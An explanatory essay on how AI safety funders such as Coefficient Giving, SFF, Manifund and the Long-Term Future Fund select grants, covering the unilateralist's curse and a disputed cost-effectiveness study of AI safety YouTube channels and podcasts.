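Donors who dislike the thought of achieving nothing can focus on what they achieve as a group. Greaves and colleagues note that the problem between Rio and Renzo disappears if each cares about the difference they make together. If 50 donors who can each afford two of the $100,000 grants pool their money, they will almost certainly fund at least one success, provided the grants succeed or fail independently.

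## How do funders choose which proposals to back?

Nobody knows the odds that a new AI podcast will matter, so a funder that accepts long shots has to decide whose guess to trust and how many other people must agree before it makes a grant. Expected value reasoning doesn't settle either question. EA Funds says in *Grantmaking approach* that grantmakers may not calculate an expected value for every proposal, and that the concept mainly helps them judge when a risk is worth taking.

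### Coefficient Giving

Applicants to Coefficient Giving can respond to a published call for proposals, such as the capacity-building call that covers films and podcasts. A staff member, called the grant investigator, then takes charge of the proposal and argues for it internally. Investigators used to work from a list of questions, but the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, later replaced the list with a more formal template for writing up each grant.

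The investigator considers how much good the project would do if it met all its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were badly misguided. Coefficient Giving uses these two cases as a rough substitute for estimating the probability of every outcome. For an AI documentary, the best case might be a law that makes a catastrophe less likely, and the worst case might be a political backlash that makes such a law impossible. The investigator also records forecasts of how the grant will go and compares the expected return with the funding bar.

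Senior leaders then have to approve the grant. Their approval is conditional at first, and the investigator may have to rework the proposal with the applicant and resubmit it. After that, Coefficient Giving collects the applicant's details, checks for legal restrictions and formally recommends the grant to a funding partner, because the company that employs most of its staff doesn't generally pay grants itself.

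Despite these checks, the leaders often defer to the staff who know a field best. Experienced staff can also approve some "discretionary" grants through a much shorter process, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days. An applicant's prospects therefore depend heavily on a single investigator. Investigators often move in the same circles as the people they fund, so Coefficient Giving requires each of them to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could bias a decision.

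### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides the decision among several outside evaluators, called recommenders, and combines their opinions with an algorithm called the S-process. Each recommender reads the applications and estimates how much good an applicant's first dollars would do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. A filmmaker's first $100,000 might pay for filming and the next $100,000 for editing, while a third might add little beyond a better launch event.

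Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to divide among three applicants in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each of them values an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10, 7, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Podcast | 6, 5, 1 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Campaign | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 1 |

The algorithm alternates between Ana and Ben. On each turn, it spends $100,000 where that recommender's numbers are highest, given what the applicants already have.

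1. Ana's money goes to the documentary, which she values at 10.
2. Ben's goes to the podcast, which he values at 6.
3. Ana's goes to the documentary again, because she values its second $100,000 at 7 and the podcast's second at only 5.
4. Ben's goes to the campaign. The podcast already has $100,000, and he values its next $100,000 at 4, which is less than the 5 he gives the campaign.

The documentary ends up with $200,000, and the podcast and the campaign with $100,000 each. The result is the same if Ben goes first.

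If SFF had averaged the two sets of numbers, the podcast and the documentary would have received $200,000 each and the campaign nothing. The S-process funds the campaign because Ben likes it, even though Ana thinks it is worthless. SFF intends this result because it would rather fund a project that excites one recommender than one that everybody finds acceptable.

The funders also decide how far to trust each recommender. If they gave Ben three turns for each of Ana's, his money would go to the podcast, the campaign and the podcast again, and the documentary would get only $100,000. The real algorithm works in much smaller steps. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers, and the funders can adjust the final amounts.

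These discussions matter because the algorithm deals poorly with projects that could do harm. Ana can't stop the campaign by giving it a zero, so if she expects it to backfire, she has to talk Ben into lowering his numbers or persuade the funders to step in. Recommenders also have a reason not to be frank, since two people who both want to fund the podcast would each prefer the other to pay for it.

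### Manifund

On Manifund, applicants publish their proposals, including a budget and the minimum they need to start, and anyone can comment. A regrantor, who has a budget from a donor, can then commit money to a project and usually explains why in public. Other donors can also contribute. If the total doesn't reach the minimum by the deadline, the donors keep their money. Manifund's staff check that a grant is legal and charitable before they pay it, but they don't judge whether it is the best use of the regrantor's budget.

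A film-maker whom nine regrantors ignore can therefore still get a grant from the tenth. The open comments provide some protection, because a critic can warn the regrantor before the money goes out. But critics have little to gain from attacking a stranger's project under their own name, so a page with no objections is weak evidence that nobody has any.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), now closed, is the easiest of the four to study because it used to explain its decisions in unusual detail. In the spring of 2019 its five managers, who were volunteers with other jobs, considered almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had arrived after applications closed, and they reopened the round for two weeks.

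At first the managers scored the applications and chose those with the highest totals. Some of them disliked the result. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, said that scoring favoured grants that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was especially keen on. So each manager instead listed grants worth 15% of the budget, which would go ahead mostly at that manager's discretion unless a colleague vetoed them. Each also listed grants worth 45% of the budget, and they added up these suggestions until the money ran out. With five managers, as much as three quarters of the budget could go to grants that only one person had chosen.

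The manager who was most excited about a grant normally wrote the public explanation, if they had time. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund, then checked whether it could legally and practically make the grant. Habryka wrote the explanations for both grants below, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019).

### $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos

Miles applied for money to make videos about AI alignment. He wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with hard, unsolved problems and jobs to offer. He also wanted to give researchers something to share with people who would never read a technical paper. Finally, he hoped that making the videos would push him to study the subject and become a researcher himself.

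Habryka thought that video was a good way to explain ideas and that Miles was the only person he knew in the field who had put serious effort into getting good at it. Miles already had an audience on his own channel and on Computerphile, a popular YouTube channel about computer science. Habryka liked that Miles presented AI safety as a technical problem and didn't divide researchers into heroes and villains. Miles was trying to interest future researchers rather than attract as many viewers as possible, and he often asked researchers which ideas needed a better explanation.

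The write-up contains very little doubt. In the previous round, Miles had asked for money to make videos with RAISE, which was developing AI safety teaching material. Habryka was sceptical of RAISE's product and thought Miles would do better to make his own videos, though the new grant left him free to work with RAISE.

One reader of the write-up asked why the fund's managers or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, didn't make the videos themselves, quickly and for far less money. Defenders of the grant replied that few people can both write a good script and explain hard ideas on camera, and that $39,000 was cheap for a year's work by somebody who could and who already had viewers. Another reader dismissed Miles's videos as unsuccessful, and Habryka replied that this critic had offered no evidence.

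The defenders had the stronger argument. The managers could watch the videos and see how many people had watched them, which is much better evidence than most applicants can offer. But an audience shows only that Miles could do what he proposed. The 2019 write-up barely addressed the separate question of whether more interest in AI safety would be good.

In 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles another $60,000, Habryka put the chance that it was harmful for the field to grow at that time at 5% or more. Growth might make researchers harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas or attract people without the talent to contribute. He didn't estimate how bad this would be. If the chance was exactly 5%, Miles's videos would still do good on average as long as the harm from growth was less than 19 times the benefit (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

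### $28,000 for a rationalist novel

Mikhail Yagudin made a much stranger proposal in the same round. He wanted to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 teenagers at two mathematics competitions, the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The book is fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. It is about 2,000 pages long and would fill four hardback volumes. The competitions' organisers would hand out the books as prizes.

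Habryka divided the case for the grant into three questions:

- **Does the book change its readers?** He wrote that a substantial number of the leading people in his community had come to it through the novel, including some of the fund's managers and grantees. He also believed that it taught scientific thinking unusually well, because its characters form hypotheses and drop them when the evidence goes the other way.
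- **Are these the right readers?** He expected the contestants to be extremely intelligent and young enough to change their plans, since most had not even chosen a university.
- **Could the team deliver the books?** This was the weakest part of the case. Habryka didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He took some comfort from the team's contact with SPARC, which gave similar books to similar students, and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the novel.

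He also considered the risks of trying to influence minors. He thought the organisers would know how to protect them, and that little could go badly wrong.

The proposal attracted more criticism than Miles's did. One critic thought it fell far short of the standard of evidence demanded by effective altruism, the movement the fund belonged to, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. If the aim was to interest students in the movement, this critic argued, several books about it were cheaper and more relevant, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. The critic also argued that mathematics champions hardly needed help learning to reason, if that was the aim. Others worried that students who disliked the novel would think worse of the people promoting it, or that its length would deter some students from starting it.

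Habryka replied that a grantmaker should fund whatever seems most effective, even when the reasons are hard to prove to outsiders, and should then explain those reasons as well as possible. He cared more about helping the students think clearly than about recruiting them. Another supporter said mathematical talent doesn't guarantee good judgement about other questions. Yagudin pointed out that the organisers had read the novel themselves, and that this had helped persuade them to give out any book at all. Habryka thought a full set would impress students more than a booklet of the early chapters and was worth roughly $30 extra per student, though he called it a close decision.

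The evidence about the book's effects was poor. Habryka knew many people whom it had influenced, but he was far less likely to meet readers whom it hadn't. The same survivorship bias affects stories about famous philanthropic successes. The managers who loved the book were also badly placed to judge how a typical teenager in Kyiv would react to it.

Even so, the grant didn't need to work often to be worthwhile. The books cost about $43 per student. If just one of the 650 students became an AI safety researcher because of the novel, the fund would have paid $28,000 for a new researcher. In the same round, it gave several existing researchers $30,000 each for one project. The critics were right that nobody had shown a success rate as high as one in 650, but no study of a reasonable size could have shown it. Demanding such evidence would have meant rejecting the proposal whether or not it was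 any good.

In the end, a private donor paid for the books instead of the fund, before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided.

### One enthusiast or a committee?

Habryka championed both grants, and the selection method gave a lot of weight to one manager's enthusiasm. Coefficient Giving defends this approach by arguing that compromise tends to remove whatever is unusual about an idea. It argues that if committees of experienced professionals had launched every startup, the world would have many solid businesses and few breakthroughs.

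Suppose five managers score two proposals out of 10. All five give a training course a 7. One gives a strange film a 10, and the other four give it a 5. The course has the higher average, 7 to 6, but whether it should win depends on why the managers disagree. If the film's supporter has worked with the director and the others have only read the proposal, the 10 is the best-informed score. If all five know equally little, the 10 is probably a mistake. When five people make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the funder is choosing among evaluators rather than proposals.

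A funder should therefore ask what the enthusiast knows that the others don't. Habryka could give a good answer for Miles, whose skill as a presenter anybody could check, but his answer for the novel was mainly that it had worked on people like himself.

The choice of method may matter less than its supporters think. When the LTFF's managers switched from combined scores to individual lists, the new method added one grant, removed another, and left the rest of the round roughly the same. This wasn't a fair test, because the same five people had already spent weeks discussing the applications. Two groups that had never met might have disagreed much more.

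### The unilateralist's curse

A project that needs only one supporter becomes more likely to go ahead as more funders consider it, even if it is a bad idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it will help. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

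Suppose a harmful campaign has a true value of −1. Each funder's estimate of that value has an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and funders back anything they estimate to be worth more than 0. A single funder approves the campaign only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five funders judge the campaign independently, the chance that all of them reject it is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. At least one funder therefore backs it about 58% of the time, even though each is as careful as before.

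The obvious remedy is to require more than one funder to agree. The table compares the harmful campaign with a good one whose true value is +1.

| Who has to approve | Harmful campaign goes ahead | Good campaign goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two of five | 18% | 99.7% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

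Requiring unanimity almost always blocks the harmful campaign, but it also blocks the good one more than half the time. A majority vote does far better, at least in this example. Requiring only a second supporter removes most of the extra danger and blocks almost no good projects.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three ways to limit the unilateralist's curse. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk to each other, each can allow for whoever goes ahead probably being an optimist. Or they can defer to the group, for instance by following a majority vote.

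Making this allowance means setting a higher threshold for funding. Each of the five funders would have to require an estimated value of at least 0.83, instead of 0, to bring the harmful campaign's chance of being funded back down from 58% to 16%. The good campaign would still have a 98% chance of being funded if all five considered it. But a funder often doesn't know who else has seen a proposal. If it raised its threshold and was the only one considering the good campaign, that campaign's chance would fall from 84% to 57%.

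These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because real funders' errors are not independent. AI safety funders ask many of the same people for references and read many of the same arguments. If all five made exactly the same error, the harmful campaign would get money 16% of the time, just as with one funder, and a majority vote wouldn't lower that rate.

A defender of hits-based giving can also object to how the model treats very good projects. In the model, a project with a true value of +5 impresses practically everyone, but Karnofsky argued that the best opportunities often look bad to most people. If he is right, evaluators tend to make the same mistake about such projects, and a majority vote will reject the grants whose successes were supposed to make up for the failures of the others.

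How much agreement a project needs among funders therefore depends largely on whether it could do serious harm. If the worst outcome of a podcast is that nobody listens, the unilateralist's curse only costs a donor some money, and one enthusiastic funder is enough. A campaign that could turn a political party against AI regulation would affect every other group working on the issue, so its funder has a good reason to ask what others think. Habryka favoured a compromise in which separate teams of grantmakers assess the same proposals independently but warn each other about possible harm. This preserves the second chance for unusual ideas and requires the teams to share only their warnings, though it works only if they take those warnings seriously.

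The LTFF's managers had a veto, but neither the S-process nor Manifund is designed to give one critic that power. Even a veto can't stop an outside donor from funding a project. The 2019 round included a $20,000 grant for someone who wanted to help people in the field avoid burnout. The Centre for Effective Altruism declined to pay a revised version of the grant because it fell outside the fund's usual scope, and a private donor who had heard about the application paid instead. Nobody had claimed that this project was dangerous, but someone could fund a dangerous one in the same way.

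### What applicants can't see

Despite their differences, these funders all want evidence that the applicant has done similar work, a clear idea of what the project will produce, and some assurance that it won't do much damage. A film-maker with a popular channel, a finished script and a calm tone will do well under all four procedures.

Funders give small grants some leeway. The Long-Term Future Fund did less checking than usual on its smallest grant of the 2019 round, $10,000 for a student, partly because the grant seemed unlikely to do harm. The writer Scott Alexander took a similar attitude in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), when he gave $5,000 to a project based on an idea he had once suggested as a joke. The project will use AI to write several thousand novels about AI behaving well, in the hope that future AI systems will learn from them.

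The emphasis on past work fits awkwardly with the claim that philanthropists find people whom others overlook. Someone making a first documentary has no track record, so the funder has to rely on personal impressions and references. Habryka estimated that it took at least five extra hours, and often ten, to assess an applicant nobody on the team knew anything about. He expected the average grant to do more harm than good if the managers skipped this work. They therefore turned down some good plans from people they had no time to investigate.

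He denied that applicants had to know a manager personally, and he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 recipients he wrote about. But it helped applicants a great deal if someone the managers trusted could vouch for them. Relying on such references is a sensible way to save time, but it is unfair to a talented film-maker in Lagos who has never met anyone in AI safety.

Personal ties between fund managers and applicants can create conflicts of interest. In 2019, Habryka recommended a grant to someone who lived in the same shared house as him, and disclosed the connection. By 2020, donors were asking about such conflicts, and EA Funds was planning stricter rules for grants to managers' acquaintances. Two managers stayed out of decisions on organisations where they studied or worked. Alexander brought in an outside funder to handle a conflict over a friend's project.

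Some rejections have nothing to do with a proposal's quality. The LTFF turned down some applicants in 2019 because they had asked for less than its $10,000 minimum. Alexander's programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. He told the other applicants that many of their ideas were great, but that he had run out of money, couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them, or had a complicated conflict of interest.

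Applicants rarely learn which of these reasons applied to them. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing a detailed account of every grant it made, and funders say even less about the proposals they reject. In 2019 Habryka offered to explain any rejection to applicants who agreed to make the explanation public, and several accepted.

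## How much attention does the money buy?

The funder of a video can see within weeks how many people watched it and for how long, but any effect on policy may take years. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compares ten AI safety channels and podcasts using viewing figures. Austin Chen runs Manifund and Marcus Abramovitch is one of its regrantors, so both had a practical interest in the answer. They called their study *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* because GiveWell publishes spreadsheets that anyone can check and change. Global health evaluators can compare charities by the cost of an extra year of healthy life, and Abramovitch wanted a similar unit for AI safety.

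### The formula

His starting point is the *viewer-minute*, one minute of a video watched by one person. He multiplies viewer-minutes by three weights to get *quality-adjusted viewer-minutes* (QAVMs), then divides by the cost:

QAVM per dollar = (views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Abramovitch collected views and lengths with a script. When creators didn't send him their own data, he assumed that the average view lasted 33% of the video. On that assumption, a 12-minute video with 100,000 views gets 396,000 viewer-minutes.

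**Qa, the quality of the audience,** is 1 for a random person in the world. It is higher for viewers who have more influence, money or talent, or who are at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expects most values to lie between 1 and 10, and nearly all between 0.1 and 100. An audience of only the US president might score a billion.

**Qf, the fidelity of the message,** measures how important a message is and how well viewers take it in. The average AI safety video by Robert Miles scores 1. If an evaluator thinks four minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles's, that video scores 0.25. Scores normally range from 0.01 to 10.

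**Qm, the alignment of the message,** runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants people to hear. In Abramovitch's example, an evaluator who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety gives a message urging them to do so a 1. If the evaluator values a call to pause AI half as much, that call gets 0.5. A call to build AI as fast as possible might get −1.

Qa could in theory be negative, but Abramovitch suggests ignoring this, so the formula counts a video as harmful only when Qm is negative. It therefore misses a video that puts people off the subject despite having a message the evaluator likes, unless the evaluator lowers one of the weights by hand.

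Qf and Qm also both seem to include the importance of the message, so an evaluator who thinks a video's subject is trivial could mark it down twice.

Abramovitch includes the creators' time in the cost at a market rate, even if nobody paid them, so that they don't look efficient just because they were living on their savings. He subtracts income from advertising and sponsors because it didn't come from donors.

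### One channel, step by step

Miles hadn't replied when Abramovitch made his first estimate, so it relied on public information:

1. The script and the 33% assumption gave 31.6 million viewer-minutes.
2. Miles had made videos for about ten years. At roughly $100,000 a year, the total cost came to $1 million, which works out at about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar.
3. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Fidelity was 1 by definition, and alignment was also 1, so the combined weight was 12 × 1 × 1 = 12.
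4. The result is 31.6 million × 12 ÷ $1 million, or about 379 QAVM per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen report that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. They describe this as two and a half to five hours of attention, but those hours are weighted, so the actual viewing time can be much shorter. At a weight of 12, a dollar that buys 150 QAVM buys 12.5 minutes of viewing.

The best results came from two channels that earned money, AI Species and the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips generally did worse. AI in Context, a channel run by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, did well after spending over $100,000 on one video, when others spent $10,000 to $20,000. Chen had half expected cheaper videos to do best.

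### Is this better than buying adverts?

Abramovitch compared the channels with three other ways to buy attention. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about $0.03 for a view of about 15 seconds, which buys 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10. A 30-second advert during the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, so it bought 60 million viewer-minutes, or about 8 per dollar. He gave this mainly American audience a weight of 3, which brings the advert to 24 QAVM per dollar.

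None of these figures includes the cost of making the video or advert. Leaving it out favours the adverts, but only slightly for the Super Bowl, where an extra $1 million for production would lower the result from 7.5 viewer-minutes per dollar to 6.7.

The weights make a bigger difference. It isn't fair to compare 150 to 300 *quality-adjusted* minutes with 8 plain ones. On plain minutes, Miles beats YouTube promotion by about 4 to 1 instead of 47 to 1. The weight of 3 for Americans is also low by Abramovitch's own reasoning. He and Chen considered using income as a rough guide to Qa, which would have given the average American a 7, but thought this too controversial. A weight of 7 would raise the Super Bowl advert to more than 50 QAVM per dollar.

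Even so, the channels probably offer more attention for the money, because people choose to watch them, while an advert interrupts something else. 80,000 Hours reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it spent less on digital adverts and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact.

### What happened when creators checked the numbers

Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips about AI safety on TikTok, objected that Abramovitch had underestimated the time people spent watching them by a factor of ten. Abramovitch had also put Trazzi's costs at $24,000, although Trazzi had worked only four weeks on his grant at $2,000 a week. Using Trazzi's figures raised his result from 18 to 389 QAVM per dollar.

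Abramovitch stood by the higher cost and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and the unpaid weeks had also produced views. Trazzi accepted this figure for the sake of argument and supplied a total of 4.15 million viewer-minutes, or about 160 per dollar.

Both men at first called these numbers QAVMs or accepted that label, but 18 and 389 are almost certainly plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch had given the TikTok clips a combined weight of 0.1. At that weight, all 4.15 million minutes would come to 16 QAVM per dollar at a cost of $26,000, and only 52 at $8,000. Trazzi thought the weight should be about 1, which would give 160 per dollar at the $26,000 cost. Even after they had agreed on the viewing time and the cost, their answers differed by a factor of ten.

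Miles also replied, with equally large corrections. His channel had 46.4 million viewer-minutes, but the study had left out his appearances on Computerphile, where most people watch him. He estimated these at another 97 million, or 75 million without the earliest ones, which didn't depend on his funding. He also believed he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Together, these changes would make him 12.5 to 14.8 times as cost-effective as the study implied.

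Chen replied that the $1 million was supposed to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. On that basis the improvement is about fourfold, all from the extra viewing. Computerphile deserves part of the credit for that viewing because it already had a large audience, and the calculation leaves out its costs.

| What changed | First estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips, viewer-minutes per dollar | 18 | 160 |
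| Miles, viewer-minutes per dollar at a cost of $1 million | 32 | 121 to 144 |
| Miles, viewer-minutes per dollar at a cost of $300,000 | not estimated | 404 to 479 |
| Cost of the animation channel Rational Animations | about $3.5 million | $4.4 million |

The error about Rational Animations matters least, though it looks large in dollars. Abramovitch added up the grants he could find and allowed 10% for others, but the channel then told him it had received more. The correction lowers its viewer-minutes per dollar by about a fifth. The channel ranked eighth both with and without the quality weights, mainly because it had spent more than all the others combined.

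The assumption that people watch a third of each video fits ordinary YouTube videos well. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, reported 30–35%, and the two main AI in Context videos later averaged 29% and 35%. The same figure seems much too high for podcasts. Trazzi's most popular ones averaged 12%, so the study may have overstated podcast viewing about threefold. Abramovitch started building a better estimate based on length but gave it up when creators began sending real data, so the ranking mixes measured figures with guesses. Trazzi complained that readers couldn't easily tell which were which.

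Abramovitch's estimate for the Future of Life Institute's podcast used the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, although the $500,000 cost appeared to be for the podcast alone. Trazzi counted about 1 million views for the podcast and about 12 million for three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch agreed that the estimate had a wide margin of error.

Trazzi also suspected that some podcasts had bought many of their views, citing, for example, videos with 20,000 views and only 50 likes, a rate 20 to 40 times lower than he would expect. Abramovitch replied that advertising is a legitimate expense and already counts as a cost. This is a good answer if the creator supplies real viewing times, but not if the evaluator assumes them. If a podcaster pays $0.03 a view to promote a one-hour episode and the viewers leave after 15 seconds, the true result is about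 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Under the 33% assumption, each viewer is counted as watching almost 20 minutes, and the estimate rises to 660 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Trazzi had asked Abramovitch to delay publication and offered to help with the data. Chen explained that he and Abramovitch together had about a quarter of one person's working time for the project, and preferred to publish early and take corrections in public. This improved the numbers quickly, but only for creators who noticed and replied. The other creators' figures remained as the script had produced them.

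### Who decides what a viewer is worth?

Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the same channels without quality weights, first by views per dollar, then by the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes per dollar (the square root of their product, after scaling both). The table shows seven of the ten channels.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
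| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Dickens used the study's original data. Trazzi's corrected viewing time would put him first in both rankings.

Miles is near the bottom of both lists, and he ends up above the study's range for good channels mainly because of the weight of 12 for his audience. Abramovitch arrived at that weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch thought 12 was, if anything, too low.

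About 46 of the 50 were people he met at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social event, which he acknowledged biased the sample. Trazzi added that Miles was bound to come to mind first because he had been almost the only person making such videos for years.

The survey suggests that many people who matter to AI safety have watched Miles, but Qa should measure what proportion of his viewers matter to AI safety. That proportion could be small even if nearly everyone who matters to AI safety has watched him.

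A better argument from Abramovitch was that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile and are young people who like technical puzzles. He noted that the trading firm Jane Street pays heavily to advertise on mathematics channels with modest audiences. Advertising rates are at least a measure of audience quality that the evaluator doesn't choose. Spartz said that YouTube rates are typically $3 to $10 per 1,000 views for long videos, and that views of short clips are worth 10 to 100 times less. Trazzi used the same measure in his own defence, noting that advertisers paid $14.80 per 1,000 views on his YouTube channel.

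But advertisers want viewers who will buy things, whereas Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

Trazzi's YouTube interviews show how quickly disagreements about weights compound. Abramovitch gave them a combined weight of 0.2, and Trazzi proposed 6 × 0.45 × 1 = 2.7, more than 13 times as much. Trazzi pointed out that *Cognitive Revolution*, which had a weight 12 times his, had republished one of his interviews. It is hard to justify weighting the same conversation 12 times as heavily on another channel unless the audience there is very different.

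Trazzi had an obvious interest in a higher weight, but he also lowered one of his own. He first gave his TikTok clips 0.9 for fidelity, then halved this after seeing that Abramovitch had given *Cognitive Revolution* only 0.5. Abramovitch had earlier criticised Trazzi's grant in public and denied that this affected the score. He invited everyone to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

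This openness is a strength because a funder can see exactly where it disagrees. It also means that two funders with different values can't use the study to settle which channel to support. Chen was more confident in the order of the channels than in the value of one QAVM, but the order also depends on the weights.

The choice of channels also matters. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews with AI researchers reach politicians and technology executives. Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes were about AI safety and nobody in the survey had named him. Another reader asked why Abramovitch couldn't have included him with a low weight instead.

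### The next dollar

The study divides a channel's total results to date by its total costs. A funder needs to know what *another* $100,000 would achieve, which Abramovitch acknowledged is a different question.

Dividing by net cost can distort the estimate for a project that earns revenue, and *Cognitive Revolution* is the clearest case. The podcast cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, for a net cost of $250,000. Another $200,000 from sponsors would reduce the net cost to $50,000 and make the podcast look five times as cost-effective. Once it broke even, the formula would divide by zero. Abramovitch wrote that its revenues "somewhat" broke his formulas. Yet a podcast that covers its own costs may need a donation least, and a grant to it may have little counterfactual impact.

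AI in Context offers a rare chance to check a channel's average against the results of its next video. The study could judge the channel only on its first big video, about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned at the time that the next video would probably do less well. Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) later gave figures for both that video and the second, which covered the "MechaHitler" episode involving Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok.

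| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The last row is calculated from the others. A funder who expected the second video to match the first's 525 viewer-minutes per dollar would have been disappointed by the 144 it achieved, although that is still excellent compared with paid promotion. The second video had been out for three months less, but this probably explains little of the difference, because viewing of both had already fallen off sharply.

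80,000 Hours had expected the first video to get only 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it got at least 178 times as many. With 50,000 views of the same average length, it would have produced about 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, less than an ordinary YouTube promotion. Such a large gap between forecast and result is typical of a high-variance grant.

The cost also leaves out some advantages that money can't easily buy. 80,000 Hours announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. The subject was popular too, since a BBC video about the same scenario also did unusually well. A new creator with $160,000 could have covered the same subject but wouldn't have had the newsletter to promote the video.

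Dickens suggested adjusting each channel's average according to how many videos it had made, which is the same correction used for the optimizer's curse. Miles's long record gives a fairly good idea of his next video's audience, but the average for a channel with one hit should move much closer to the typical result.

The host of Doom Debates, which came last in all of Dickens's rankings, complained of the opposite mistake. He argued that most of his show's expected value lay in the chance that it would grow enormously, and that a channel in its first year looks bad beside one that has had ten years to find an audience. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict a lot of it. Past viewing is the right basis for judging what a grant has done, but a funder looking for hits can't choose its next grants on past viewing alone.

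The ten channels are also a selective sample, because creators who gave up after three videos don't appear on lists of AI safety YouTubers. If one channel produced 200 QAVM per dollar and four failed channels that each cost the same produced none, the average for all five would be 40 QAVM per dollar. One commenter raised this objection to using the study to judge video-making as a whole.

Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses the figures in roughly this way, telling prospective fellows that each dollar invested in AI safety video yields about 120 viewer-minutes and calling this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". The plan was to pay 20 newcomers for three months of full-time work, but an average of established channels is least informative about newcomers. Abramovitch had written that his study shouldn't cause large changes in what gets funded.

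### Is the hundredth minute worth as much as the first?

The formula counts one person watching for 60 minutes the same as 60 people watching for one minute each. One reader would rather have 100 million people see a two-minute introduction than 4 million see an hour-long one, even though the hour-long video has more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). Most people put the important things first, so later minutes probably add less.

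Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he was fairly sure he would prefer the long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. That implies he values an hour roughly 17 to 25 times as much as two minutes, a little less than the 30 times in his formula. Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes each person watches, which would make an hour worth only about six times as much as two minutes and favour the two-minute introduction by about four to one. Nobody could apply the logarithm to the channels, because creators don't see how long each person watches across many videos.

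Defenders of long videos argued that hardly anyone changes career because of a 45-second clip. Spartz said short-form creators struggle to get their followers to buy anything or join a group, let alone attend a protest. But one commenter thought clips were useful because they lead a platform to recommend more videos on the subject. A clip may also be the first thing a viewer has seen about AI risk, while many podcast listeners are already convinced.

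Abramovitch planned to extend the method to articles and books, and to give reading more weight because it takes more effort. A trustworthy comparison would be useful to funders and charities. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) announced a new edition of its career guide with two extra chapters on AI. The charity now has to divide its effort between books and films, and an hour of reading isn't obviously worth the same as an hour of watching.

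### Counting something other than minutes

One commenter compared a QAVM to a mosquito net, which is useful only if it prevents malaria. Watching a video is likewise useful only if it leads to something else, whereas a year of healthy life is good in itself. The commenter also argued that videos work in different ways, so a QAVM from a TikTok clip and one from a podcast might lead to quite different things.

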